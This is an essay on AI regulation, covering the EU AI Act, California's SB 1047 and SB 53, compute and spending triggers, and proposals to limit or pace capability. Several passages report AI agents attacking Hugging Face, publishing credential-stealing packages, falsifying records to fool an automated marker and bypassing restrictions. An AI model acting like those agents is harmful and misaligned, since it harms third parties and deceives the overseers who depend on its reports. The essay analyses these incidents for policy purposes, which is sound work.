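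Under the EU AI Act, every developer that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, roughly the most capable ones, whose failures could do harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

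A common approximation for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU's threshold. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can try to persuade the Commission that it does not belong in the group, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold.

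The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and must assess and reduce any risks found. The developer must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and protect the model against theft. These duties regulate the developer rather than particular uses, because they apply however customers plan to use the model.

The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025. The code lists four systemic risks that developers must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment, deception and self-replication among its possible sources. A company that signs the code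 therefore commits to looking for the dangers that norms on weapons and surveillance don't cover. Signing is voluntary; OpenAI signed, but Meta refused.

The duties on developers began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Lawmakers have meanwhile postponed the duties for high-risk uses, which were the core of the 2021 draft, so the developer duties are enforceable first even though they were added later. The analyst Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, doubts that the Commission will achieve much, because he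 considers enforcement against leading developers politically fragile.

### Internal models and armies

The chapter applies to models that a developer has put on the EU market. The Act's preamble excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines how this applies to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, but it is unclear whether the law required it to.

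A small share of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. LawAI argues that the Act covered the incident because Sol was involved, and that OpenAI therefore also had to report on the unreleased prototype that the other agents ran on. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report. Some lawyers read the Act more broadly and argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development. Even on that reading, it would be hard to argue that the Act covers a model its developer intends to keep for itself.

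The definition of a serious incident causes further doubt. Lawmakers wrote it for AI systems with a set purpose and did not adapt it when they added the chapter on models. It covers death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Stolen code and passwords do not clearly fit any of these categories, since lawyers seem to read "property" here as physical objects. The Commission's guidelines also include serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind the courts. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages. Some of these packages tried to steal users' credentials.

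The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU countries remain responsible for their own national security, and the Act's preamble describes international law as the better place for rules on military AI. Delegates in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons for thirteen years without agreeing on such rules. An autonomous drone built for a European army is therefore outside the Act, and no treaty specifically governs autonomous weapons. A developer that sells the same general-purpose model to military and civilian customers still has duties under the Act.

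The exemption excludes some of the most important cases for concentration of power. An intelligence agency's surveillance of its own citizens can count as national security, so a law that restricts facial recognition by the police may not apply when a security service uses it in much the same way.

### Did the rules on use lead to the rules on developers?

Governments had noticed the gap before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which is the usual explanation for the new chapter and the one LawAI gives. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was then chairing the member governments' talks, proposed an article that would have left general-purpose systems mostly outside the law. The governments' joint position of December 2022 instead applied the high-risk duties to any general-purpose system that customers might use for a high-risk purpose. Officials had prepared most of that text before ChatGPT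 appeared, and the duties in it still depended on a system's purpose.

The European Parliament proposed separate duties for the developers of large models in June 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous. That autumn France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules with codes of conduct, partly to protect their start-ups. Negotiators agreed on the two levels of duties in December. ChatGPT's popularity seems to have determined how the EU filled a gap that the technology had already exposed.

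This history gives some support to the claim that use norms develop into broader rules. The draft on uses gave lawmakers a bill, a negotiating team and a timetable, and adding a chapter was much easier than starting a new law. The broader rule also reused a definition from the narrower one, though the definition fits it badly.

However, it is weak evidence about rivals. Negotiators added the chapter before the rules on use were in force, so nobody had built up trust by obeying them. EU countries can outvote one another and take a disobedient member to court, but the United States and China can do neither to each other. Most of the companies facing the strictest duties were also foreign. Similarly, the great powers accepted nuclear non-proliferation because it mainly restricted others.

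### California's first attempt

Lawmakers in California, home to most of the leading American developers, began by proposing rules for developers rather than for particular uses of AI. In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train and, after an amendment, cost more than $100 million in computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, identify two main parts of the bill. Developers would have had to submit plans for testing their models and reducing the risk of "critical harms", such as mass casualties or damage of more than $500 million. They would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid those harms, and the state could have sued for damages if they failed to.

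The bill placed more controls on developers' internal work than the EU's chapter does. A developer needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down before training began, and could not use the model internally if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But the bill did not limit capability. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee pointed out that it neither set up a licensing system nor banned models above a certain amount of compute. The shutdown requirement covered only models the developer controlled, which answered a fear that every copy of a freely available model would need a remote off switch.

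The legislature passed the bill in August with votes from both parties, which the Carnegie Endowment called a feat that had eluded the US Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. According to the R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction*, he objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems, regardless of where people deployed them. A large model that answers customers' questions about parcels would have faced the same rules as one that helps run a power station.

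Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public false confidence. His first complaint suggests regulating risky uses, while this one suggests that the bill chose the wrong models. The first complaint is weaker when the danger is loss of control than for most other dangers, because a model that escapes while its developer is testing it has no deployment context for a regulator to consider.

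On the day of the veto, Newsom asked leading experts to help develop "workable guardrails for deploying GenAI", according to the office of the Governor of California (2024). He wanted them to study the capabilities and risks of the most advanced models, and the law that followed regulates developers, although the quoted phrase sounds like a plan to regulate uses.

### SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

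Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, in September 2025. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A July draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis July 2025* (2025) explains that threshold as a way to spare small start-ups.

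Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also protect employees who report dangers. Developers and the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services through a new channel (Governor of California, 2025). Unlike SB 1047, the law contains no general duty to take reasonable care, so a developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it has probably complied.

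SB 53 addresses misalignment directly. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025) shows that the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must explain how they manage such risks during internal use and send the state regular summaries of their assessments.

| | EU chapter, systemic risk | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53 |
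|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Highly capable models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP that cost over $100 million | Developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Main duties | Test, reduce risks, secure the model, report incidents | Plan for safety, be able to shut the model down, take reasonable care | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents |
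| Internal deployment | Uncertain if the model never reaches the EU market | Covered, with duties from before training | Covered by the framework and by summaries to the state |
| Highest penalty | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million | Damages and fines linked to the cost of training | $1 million per violation |

New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after obtaining changes that brought it close to SB 53. The act takes effect in 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold for large developers. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days for incidents that pose no immediate danger. Illinois has a similar reporting duty in SB 315. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically.

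They tested that definition on the attack on Hugging Face. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The attack caused no such harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

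OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the attack probably met the condition about testing. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, could not tell whether the agents had hidden what they did. The August investigation found that a few had falsified parts of their records, which makes it easier to argue that they were deceptive, though their target seems to have been an automated marker. Whether the attack showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe is still a matter of opinion. A developer has to judge this before it reports, even though the report is meant to help the government judge it.

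Even in a clear case, the state would learn little. In California the developer must state when the incident happened, why it counts as reportable and whether the model was in internal use at the time. It must also add a "short and plain" description. The developer also chooses how thoroughly to assess its risks, so a less careful company has less to disclose in its summaries on internal use.

In an executive order, Newsom told state agencies to recommend changes, including a new definition that covers incidents like this one. LawAI proposes that developers report events they can observe, such as a model getting round its controls or attacking another computer, even if no one is harmed. It would also give the state power to investigate. The law now focuses on catastrophes, and these changes could give the state warning before one happens.

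The state laws may not last in their present form. KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* reports that President Donald Trump issued an order against state AI laws, and that opponents expect to challenge it because only Congress can override those laws. In his *SB 53 Signing Message*, California Governor Newsom accepted that the state might have to adjust its rules if Congress adopted national standards at least as strong.

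### The case for regulating use

Newsom's complaint about deployment belongs to a wider argument that governments should regulate what people do with AI and mostly leave its development alone. Matt Perault works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has a stake in the outcome because it invests in AI start-ups. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes a person who attacks somebody with a hammer, but no special rules govern making hammers. Fraud and discrimination are likewise illegal with or without AI, so he would rather governments train prosecutors than write rules for engineers.

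Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI company Answer.AI, made a related point to the sponsors of SB 1047 in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024). He argued that a model is a general tool, like a word processor or a web browser, and that its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will ever do harm with it. He concluded that if the law holds makers liable for such harm, only big companies with large legal teams will dare to build these tools. He wanted rules for risky applications in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Two months later, in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), he recommended that laws cover complete systems and not the models inside them.

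In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in more detail why a model's developer cannot prevent misuse. Suppose a criminal wants to trick an employee into revealing a password. He asks a model to summarise the employee's public posts and then to write a persuasive email. A marketing department might make the same requests. Only the criminal's own software combines these steps into a crime, and the model has no access to that software. A developer that trained the model to refuse to write persuasive emails would hinder honest users, while the criminal could rephrase his request. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that the main defences belong "downstream", in email filters, secure browsers and staff training.

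Narayanan and Kapoor extend this reasoning to misalignment, which Perault and Howard hardly discuss. They argue that an organisation will not let a system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner told it to fetch some quickly, the owner would stop using it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Developers can use other AI tools to look for deception, and secure infrastructure limits the damage if they miss it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Their analysis excludes military AI.

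These arguments are persuasive about misuse but less so about harm that no user wants, because the hammer comparison assumes that somebody swings the hammer. Governments have also regulated manufacturing more often than Perault suggests. For example, they approve airliner designs and new medicines before anyone can sell them, because passengers and patients cannot detect the faults.

The attack on Hugging Face is also a problem for the idea of trusting AI systems gradually, because the agents did their damage during a test, before anyone had given them more important work. But downstream defences did matter, since Hugging Face discovered the break-in and locked the agents out several days before OpenAI noticed it.

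Whether rules on development favour large firms depends on which companies they cover. SB 53 imposes its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a small start-up does not need lawyers to comply with them, as Howard feared it would. It may still suffer if a larger company stops releasing models that others can build on.

Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to SB 53 than the general dispute suggests. They make an exception for transparency and support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which they expect to help whatever AI turns out to be. In May 2026 they restated their case in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They are most suspicious of measures that act on harms nobody has yet seen, burden people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypass normal lawmaking. Requiring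 a licence for every model might raise at least the first two objections. A law passed by an elected legislature that requires a company to report what its own agents have done raises far fewer, and the burden falls on a company closely involved in the conduct it reports.

Critics still reject the premise that AI is a normal technology. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that progress on alignment is urgent because of the changes that far more capable systems could bring. The two sides can agree on reporting without resolving this dispute, but a regulator who expects AI to be an ordinary technology will probably require nothing beyond reporting.

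### Why point-of-use rules miss misalignment

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some uses need regulation, but they argue that the most advanced models pose risks of deception and misalignment that are "not suited, by their nature, to be addressed at point of use". The developer creates the dangerous tendency during training, and it may do harm before the model has any users. Users can seldom detect or correct it, and they may also be its victims. If a model blackmails the person it works for, a rule telling that person to use it responsibly would make little sense.

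Lawmakers who regulate uses also have to predict them, which gets harder as models learn to do more. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar problem with the EU's list of high-risk areas, because risks may differ more within one area than between areas. In hiring, for example, AI can be used to choose who gets a job, which matters a great deal, or just to turn a scanned application into text.

Supporters of rules on use often say that such rules are the lighter burden. Ball and Ramakrishnan test this claim on HB 1709, a bill that Texas lawmakers considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and many businesses that used AI to write risk plans and impact assessments whenever a system made a decision that materially affected someone's access to work, credit, healthcare or similar things. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that an employer who advertised a job on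 social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. An employer who used a chatbot to draft the job description might have needed one too.

The Texas bill was unusually broad, and a better draft could have excluded these cases. Even so, regulating uses would generally cover far more companies than regulating developers, because between five and ten American companies build the most advanced models, while millions of businesses may use them.

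### Why compute is a poor trigger

A law that regulates developers has to define which developers it covers. SB 1047 and SB 53 use training compute, partly because a company can estimate it before training and partly because more compute has usually produced a more capable model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the link between compute and capability is weakening.

In September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, OpenAI released the first version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It was better than its competitors at mathematics and programming, and it improved further when it had more time to reason. That extra reasoning uses compute while the model is running, so it does not count as training. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in both subjects, although it was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Goemans and colleagues describe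 the more general case, in which capability gains come from outside the base model.

Regulators would also have to decide what counts as training.

- Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote. Should the compute for writing that text count?
- Training runs fail and restart from a saved copy. Should the lost work count twice?
- If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does all its running time become training?
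- If a powerful model designs a more efficient successor that falls below the line, should the successor count because of its parent?

Each question can be answered, but states may choose different answers, and companies would have reason to prefer whichever kept them below the threshold. A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As compute gets cheaper, more companies will pass 10^26 FLOP with models that are no longer close to the most advanced, and regulators will have to spend time on them.

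An OpenAI prototype did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face. According to LawAI, public information does not show whether that model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If it was not, California's duty to report incidents would not have applied to it, however much harm it caused. LawAI recommends that developers covered by the law report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including those still in training.

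A rule about large models could miss risks that do not belong to any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies, or hire someone who sabotages its security. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each too small for the rule to cover on its own.

### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to regulate the company instead, much as governments regulate banks. The law would define a kind of research, roughly the development of AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's. It would cover anyone who had spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. The threshold could instead be based on spending on compute, or on a combination of the two.

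A covered company would report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any of its models, and would file a separate report before a major decision. Nobody would need to decide whether an updated model counted as a new one. The law could also cover security, staff vetting and internal deployment.

Four cases show where this trigger improves on the others.

| Case | Model above 10^26 FLOP? | Stricter SB 53 duties? | More than $1 billion a year? |
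|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and its internal prototype | Unknown for the prototype | Yes for the company, but incident reports depend on the model | Yes |
| A company that spends $2 billion on a huge model before it sells anything | Yes | No, since it has no revenue | Yes |
| A company that matches the leaders cheaply | No | No | Probably not |
| Criminals who steal a finished model | They trained nothing | No | No |

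The spending trigger works best in the first two cases. It would cover OpenAI's prototype without anyone measuring its compute, and a well-funded start-up years before a revenue trigger would.

The Chinese company DeepSeek shows why the third case matters. In January 2025 it released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming in DeepSeek's own tests. R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same approximation as before, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. DeepSeek put the cost of the base model's final training run at under $6 million, excluding earlier research. The company's total spending is not public, but it may well have been below $1 billion. Neither trigger would then have applied, although the Commission could still have designated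 the model under the EU's rules.

Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two objections. The first is that a company might divide its research among subsidiaries to keep each below the limit. They reply that banking and labour law already treat firms under common control as one, and that so few companies could be evading the rule that attempts would be obvious. Their answer is weaker on the second objection, that dangerous capabilities could spread to developers that spend less. They suggest that society would then need stronger defences and perhaps restrictions on possessing powerful models, but they doubt such restrictions would work for long without close international cooperation.

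Their criticism of a compute trigger also applies in part to the spending trigger they propose. They expect automated research to reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but it could reduce the spending needed too. A spending trigger will probably stay useful for longer, because the leading companies tend to reinvest what they save, but it still measures what a company spends and not how dangerous the result is. Using both triggers, with a power to add companies that fall below them, would leave fewer gaps.

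### What a developer rule leaves undone

Developer rules are a third option besides use norms and capability limits. They can require a company to look for misalignment before any customer has chosen a use for the model, and they let the company build a model of any power if it follows the required procedures. This makes them easier to pass than a capability limit, at least within one country, but they depend on how well those procedures work. Nobody yet has a reliable test for hidden aims in a model, so a company might test carefully, publish everything and still lose control of its model.

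The EU's duty to reduce systemic risk goes further than California's duty to disclose, but it requires a judgment about how much risk may remain. A regulator could eventually decide that no available safeguard is good enough and forbid a developer to continue. The rule on developers would then act as a limit on that model's capabilities.

Developer rules also do little about concentration of power. A company can secure its models against thieves, report every incident and still pull far ahead of everyone else. Good security might help protect its lead. The laws give outsiders some information about models that a company keeps for itself, which would help them notice such a lead. But the laws neither require the company to share those models nor limit what its leaders may do with the advantage.

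A country without a leading developer has fewer options. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions in this position, counting the EU as one. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found were in binding law, and none outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Bans on what people do with AI were nearly four times as common as bans on what a system can do. These governments may favor rules on use partly because they have authority over the users but little over the developers.

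The EU's rules might still protect people outside the EU. A developer that changes its training methods to satisfy the Commission will probably not train a less safe version of the model for other markets, because training is expensive. But where the rules require only documents, a developer can easily prepare one set for the EU and a less detailed set for other markets.

These laws do not bind rival governments. California can demand reports from OpenAI, but neither California nor the EU can inspect a Chinese military laboratory, and China cannot confirm that American developers obey American law. As long as each side doubts the other's restraint, it has a reason to excuse its own companies when the rules slow them down.

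## Proposals to limit capability itself

Since September 2025, growing numbers of scientists, public figures and AI company employees have asked governments to go beyond the developer rules in Europe and California by banning some systems or slowing the whole field. By late November 2026, no rival governments had agreed to such a limit, though OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some of their own work.

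History supports the view that great powers will refuse a limit on capability. The view that nobody could verify compliance is weaker, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. But developers need fewer chips each year to get the same result, so verification gets harder the longer governments wait.

### Red lines, a prohibition and a slowdown

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025, calls on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits for AI that nobody may cross. Its signatories include 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The organisers distinguish red lines on uses (what people may do with AI) from red lines on behaviours (what the systems themselves can do). They do not endorse any particular red line and leave the wording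 to scientists and diplomats.

Their examples of limits on behaviour include rules of different kinds, which become clearer beside an example of a limit on use.

| Example | What it would forbid | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | Using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring | Use norm |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that help people develop them | Developer rule, since the company must test the system and hold it back |
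| Hacking agents | Uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure | Developer rule |
| Self-replication | Developing or deploying systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without permission | Capability limit |
| Termination | Developing systems that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control | Capability limit |

The campaign calls red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", and cites the American and Chinese promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. That promise restricts one use of AI, so it is little evidence that either country would accept a ban on self-replicating systems. Such a ban would also need a reliable test for self-replication. Uuk and colleagues reviewed studies of self-replication with conflicting results, which suggests that inspectors from two countries might examine the same model and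 disagree.

The organisers report that six workshops around the world produced the same six areas of concern, including loss of control. They list Britain, India, Brazil and Japan among the participating governments, but not the United States or China. The November 2026 talks in Geneva and Shenzhen led to nothing close to the agreement the organisers wanted by the end of the year.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. The statement had about 71,000 signatures by July 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald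 Trump, among the first to sign, so support for the ban extends beyond one political camp.

The statement contains no threshold or method of inspection. Nobody can measure whether a system is superintelligent before training it, so a treaty would have to limit something inspectors can measure earlier, such as the amount of compute used for training.

AI company employees made a more modest request on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 a few days later, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Dario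 Amodei. The tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), so signing the letter did not commit anyone to slowing down.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September and argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He was worried by the attack on Hugging Face and by the growing part that AI plays in building its successors. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* lists what he proposed:

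1. Each company gives independent evaluators the same access as its employees. Anthropic promised to do this alone.
2. Leading companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where necessary.
3. Democratic countries coordinate with authoritarian governments, which Amodei expected to be considerably harder.

A rule requiring developers to give evaluators access does not by itself slow the growth of AI capability. Growth would slow only if companies or governments then coordinated.

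The lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on AI developers had come to a similar view. In a letter of 4 September (New York State Assembly, 2026), they asked the companies to agree on a common framework for pacing. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, which suggests they did not expect their own laws to be enough.

### How companies and governments responded

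Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Amodei wanted waivers from competition law, which might otherwise stop rival companies from agreeing to slow down. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws before starting work on safety.

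Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Unlike a limit on capability itself, this would slow only the progress that customers see, while companies kept increasingly capable models for their own use. Unreleased models can also cause harm, as in the attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

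The leaders of several competing companies accepted the idea of a slowdown within days. Trump rejected it, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

In November, Amodei returned to the subject with proposed principles for legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) stresses that the danger depends on how carefully developers train, examine and restrain their models, which supports rules for developers as much as limits on capability.

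### What full compliance would prevent

If every country obeyed a ban on superintelligence, nobody could lose control of a superintelligent system, and no company or government could use one to dominate everyone else. Limits on particular uses cannot guarantee this, because a laboratory could build such a system without breaking them.

The ban would still allow a great deal of harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from superintelligent, so OpenAI could have complied with the ban and had the same incident. Armies and police forces could also keep using older, weaker models to choose targets or monitor a population. A lower limit on capability would prevent more of this harm, but it would also forbid more harmless work and meet more resistance.

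Slowing development gives researchers more time to understand one model before they train the next, without permanently ruling out any system. The extra time helps only if they can use it to make real progress on control, and a few weeks is short for this kind of research.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work without a law or treaty requiring it. OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI adds in its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), that it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it stopped its external cyber tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

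OpenAI paused again after another agent bypassed its restrictions on 20 September. This time it stopped all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in new safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

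These decisions show that a leading company can sometimes stop. But each pause followed an incident, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites OpenAI's own rule for models with "critical" hacking ability as a red line already in operation. The rule requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model with restrictions on hacking. OpenAI could reasonably say that it had followed the rule, since it had paused and strengthened its controls beforehand, but nobody outside the company had the authority to overrule that judgment.

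Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the obstacle to longer pauses as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every player would do better if all held back, but each gains by continuing whatever the others do. A company that pauses alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and the danger may not fall much because the rivals keep going.

Scientists have avoided this problem before. Biologists stopped the riskiest experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could meet at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to set safety rules. Emery‑Xu and colleagues explain that the halt was always temporary and worked through professional reputation and broad agreement in the field. They doubt that such pressure can hold when breaking the rules would make a company enormously rich or shift the balance of power between states. A conference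 that tried to repeat the success for AI produced principles but no concrete restrictions.

### The White House accord and the US–China dialogue

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These are rules for developers, and nobody can enforce them in court. The accord might still help with a later limit on capability, because auditors who know the companies would be useful to any government that wanted to check compliance.

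Four days earlier, the United States had announced its dialogue with China and the channel for reporting AI incidents. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next exchange would take place no later than November. By late that month, Bessent had described one new understanding, that humans should take part in decisions on major military operations, and neither side had described any other. Neither government had offered to limit what its companies may build.

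### Do great powers give up decisive weapons?

Emery‑Xu and colleagues identify four ways of governing the military side of a technology that could transform the balance of power.

- **Non-proliferation with norms of use.** A few powers keep the technology, stop others from getting it, and accept some rules on using it.
- **Verifiable limits.** All countries, including the strongest, accept a ceiling on development, and national or international inspectors check it.
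- **An international monopoly.** One international body controls the most advanced technology and shares the benefits.
- **Hegemony.** One country or company gets so far ahead that it sets the rules for everyone else.

A cap on training compute is a verifiable limit. Emery‑Xu and colleagues found no clear precedent among major powers for this kind of limit, at least where a powerful weapon had no ready substitute. They examined three treaties that look like counterexamples.

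The Biological Weapons Convention banned the development of biological weapons, but British analysts, like Nixon's advisers, saw little use for them. They expected a "negligible additional deterrent effect" beyond that of the hydrogen bomb. The Outer Space Treaty banned stationing nuclear weapons in orbit, which few officers wanted to do, but left countries free to develop the technology. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences at a time when they worked badly, and the United States withdrew from it once they began to look practical.

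The treaties that cut nuclear arsenals fit this explanation too, because when they were signed, one more warhead was worth little to either superpower. Nobody knows whether AI will reach a similar point. If every improvement still brings a military advantage, rivals will have a strong reason to keep developing AI.

This is good evidence that agreement would be hard, but not that it is impossible. Great powers have seldom faced a choice about a wholly new and decisive technology, so the lack of a precedent is weaker evidence than a hundred refusals would be. The finding also concerns weapons that threatened the enemy, whereas a system that might escape its developer threatens the country that builds it. That country therefore has a reason to hold back whatever its rival does. The strength of that reason depends on whether leaders believe in the danger, and Trump's answer to Amodei suggests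 that he thought losing the race was worse.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues consider it too early to say which of non-proliferation, verified limits or an international monopoly is most feasible. They point out that companies currently lead AI research, and that governments can bind companies in ways they cannot bind one another. Robert Trager, a co-author, has signed the call for red lines.

Observers draw opposite conclusions from the American lead. Alberto thinks China is so far behind that American companies could slow down and stay ahead. Emery‑Xu and colleagues expect a country's interest in limits to fade as its lead grows, and add that rivals would have little of equal value to offer in return for giving the lead up. Both could be right, since America could end its own slowdown whenever it liked, while a common ceiling would bind it until others agreed to lift it.

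### The objection that AI is not like uranium

Many proposals to limit AI capability borrow from nuclear history, especially the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear plants. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison for three reasons.

AI is far more general than nuclear technology, which has one overwhelmingly important military use and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. People use AI in almost every kind of work, so restricting it means giving up many more benefits.

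AI also lacks what economists call an *excludable* input, a necessary ingredient that some people can deny to others. For nuclear weapons, that ingredient is plutonium or enriched uranium. For AI, advanced chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them using machines from one Dutch supplier, ASML. But smugglers have taken large numbers of chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can partly replace chips.

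The last reason is that the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, so a slightly older model is still useful for most business and military purposes. By contrast, a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes how others treat it.

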